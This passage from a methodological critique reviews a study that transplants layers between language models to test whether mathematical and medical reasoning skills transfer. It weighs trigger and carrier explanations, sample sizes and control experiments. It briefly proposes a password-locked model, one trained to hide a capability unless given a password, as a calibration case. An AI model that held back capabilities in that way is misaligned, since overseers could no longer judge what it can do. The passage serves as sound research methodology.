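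The prompt is one possible reason for the difference. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 14B Reasoning 2512*, the model's information page, recommends a particular system prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced the Ministral models' default instruction to think in a separate draft with their own instruction when they generated the donor solutions for their similarity scores. Solution length is another possible reason, since all of these AIME solutions fitted within 20,480 tokens, while Liu and colleagues had raised the limit to 80,000 in training to avoid cutting solutions short. A donor that fails for lack of a suitable prompt may still have the skill in its weights, and transplanting those weights could have passed the skill to the recipient.

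### Donors from successive stages of training

In another model, OLMo 3 7B, Lee and colleagues copied layers 8–14 from eight stages of reasoning training into the base model. The base model alone solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. The average was 35.0 with layers from the 1,000-step donor, 47.3 with layers from the 20,000-step donor, and 41.7 with layers from the final donor.

The earliest donor is the closest the paper has to a negative donor, and its failure suggests that the gain depends on something learned later. But copying layers 10–16 from the same early donor gave 40.0, higher than the 37.3 from the final donor at that position. The gain from layers 8–14 didn't rise with the donor's skill either. Between 12,000 steps and the end of the donor's training, its correct responses on AIME 2024 rose from 63 to 85 of 120, while the transplanted model's average on MATH-87 fell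 from 44.7 to 41.7 problems. Random variation could account for much of this, because the unmodified base model solved 30, 39 and 35 problems in its three runs.

The base model is also a less suitable recipient than an instruction-tuned one. The scoring counted answers as wrong if they hit the length limit or repeated themselves, so a transplant that only made the base model finish its answers properly would have raised its score.

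### The medical exchange

Lee and colleagues also tested the method outside mathematics, using 1,273 examination questions and UltraMedical, a medical version of the Llama 8B recipient. Copying UltraMedical's layers 13–18 into the Llama model raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 69.6%, a gain of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.7 to 9.2). The medical model scored 73.0%, so R = 0.66. Putting the ordinary Llama layers into the medical model changed its accuracy by +0.9 points (−1.3 to 3.0).

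The copied layers were therefore enough to improve the ordinary model, but the medical model didn't need them. The researchers conclude that these layers carry medical competence that other layers also support. The result fits a trigger equally well, because several parts of the medical model might each bring out knowledge the ordinary model already had. An answer also counted as wrong if it didn't state a single clear choice, so part of the gain could come from better formatting. Deciding between these explanations would require counting unclear answers, trying better prompts and copying equally wide blocks from elsewhere in the medical model. The paper reports none of these checks for this exchange.

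### The verdict the evidence allows

The paper reports no self-transplant, no shuffled or random weights matched for disturbance, no clean negative donor and no ablation of the recipient's circuitry. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of reasoning training would require matched comparisons with other kinds of training.

An especially important missing comparison is a transplant of layers from the base model, which might produce the same gain just by undoing the recipient's instruction tuning. The researchers had the base model for every set, so this test would have required no training.

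The evidence supports the claim that copying these layers improves mathematics scores by a few points in most of the recipients, and that neither longer answers nor copying arbitrary donor layers explains the average gain. It doesn't establish whether the layers carry reasoning skill. The small recovery from clearly better donors and the lack of an own-donor advantage fit a trigger or a mixed case better than a carrier. Qwen 7B's shared mistakes suggest a carrier instead, and the answer may differ between models. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that imitation training, unlike reinforcement learning, gives a model new mechanisms, the Qwen and Llama donors should carry more than the Ministral ones.

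### Experiments that would settle it

Ministral 3B, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B would be enough recipients for a follow-up. They had the largest gains on the 413 new problems, and their transplants came from both kinds of donor.

The number of problems matters more than the number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. With one answer per question, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, it becomes

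n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. On MATH-87 the transplants fixed or broke about 14% of problems, which makes V about 0.14. Detecting a 3-point difference in one recipient then takes about 1,200 problems. The 413 new problems could reliably detect only a 5-point difference, larger than any gain observed on them. Three recipients with 1,200 problems each could detect an average difference of 1.7 points if their changes are independent.

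AIME is too small for this purpose. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) pooled 135 problems from 2022 to 2026, then removed those that overlapped with its training and validation data, leaving 80. Even with all 135 problems, 16 answers to each, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' success rates, the smallest detectable difference would be about 5 points. A better source is the 12,000 training problems for the constant vectors. The experimenter could hold back 1,200 of them for testing, or write new problems in case the models have already seen these.

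| Experiment | Result that favours a trigger | Result that favours a carrier or mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base model's layers instead of the donor's | Most of the gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Make 19 shams from shuffled weight changes, matched for disturbance | Some shams do as well as the transplant | No sham does as well |
| Train a vector at every layer, then add the transplant | The vectors match the transplant, which adds nothing to them | The transplant adds most of its gain to the vectors' gain |
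| Train two donors with different planted errors | The recipient makes neither error | The recipient makes the error of whichever donor supplied the layers |

The first three experiments require 24 conditions, including the unmodified recipient and the real transplant. With three recipients and 1,200 problems, that makes 86,400 answers, about as many as in the paper's comparison of positions. The experimenter should correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this and can calculate sample sizes.

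The fourth experiment needs new donors, but one recipient is enough. If the recipient makes a planted error on 10% of relevant questions with one donor's layers and on 1% with the other's, about 100 questions for each donor would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third donor, trained on text without mathematics, could serve as a negative donor. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses such a model differently, adding to the recipient only the difference between the donor's weights and those of a control model trained on the same amount of general text. This preserves the recipient's instruction tuning and removes changes that the donor shares with the control.

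An ablation could come later. These transplants gain only a few points, so even losing the entire gain would be hard to detect as an interaction.

### An order of work for a new study

A new study should begin with the controls that cost least and can rule out an interpretation early.

1. Copy the recipient's weights into itself, then copy every donor weight into it. These checks take minutes.
2. Measure donor and recipient on at least 1,000 problems, with the prompts their developers recommend. If the donor is not clearly better, choose another donor.
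3. Run the unmodified recipient twice and search for better prompts. If a prompt matches the transplant's score, there is no gain left that requires a carrier.
4. Copy the same layers from existing negative donors, such as the base model or an early checkpoint.
5. Run at least 19 matched shams, with the same search as the real transplant if a search chose the layers.
6. Train a constant vector to estimate the recipient's ceiling, then vary the dose and see where the score levels off.
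7. Train donors with different planted errors and put their layers into several recipients.
8. Ablate the recipient's circuit. This comes last because the experimenter must first find the circuit and show that the recipient needs it when prompted.

Before step 4, the experimenter should calibrate the controls on cases where the answer is known. A password-locked model is one known trigger case. The Ministral reasoning models may provide another without any training. If one of them scores much higher with its recommended prompt than without it, the experimenter can derive a fixed direction from the prompted model's activations and transplant it into the unprompted model. The weights are identical, so the recipient already has the skill, and the controls should identify the direction as a trigger. For a case where the component carries the behaviour, the experimenter can use a task invented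 after the recipient's training and a donor that has learned it.

The calibration cases should produce gains about as large as the one under study, because controls that correctly identify a trigger that adds 60 points may fail when the gain is only 4. The calibration set should also include several cases of each kind. Even controls that correctly identify all 10 of 10 known triggers could have a true error rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).
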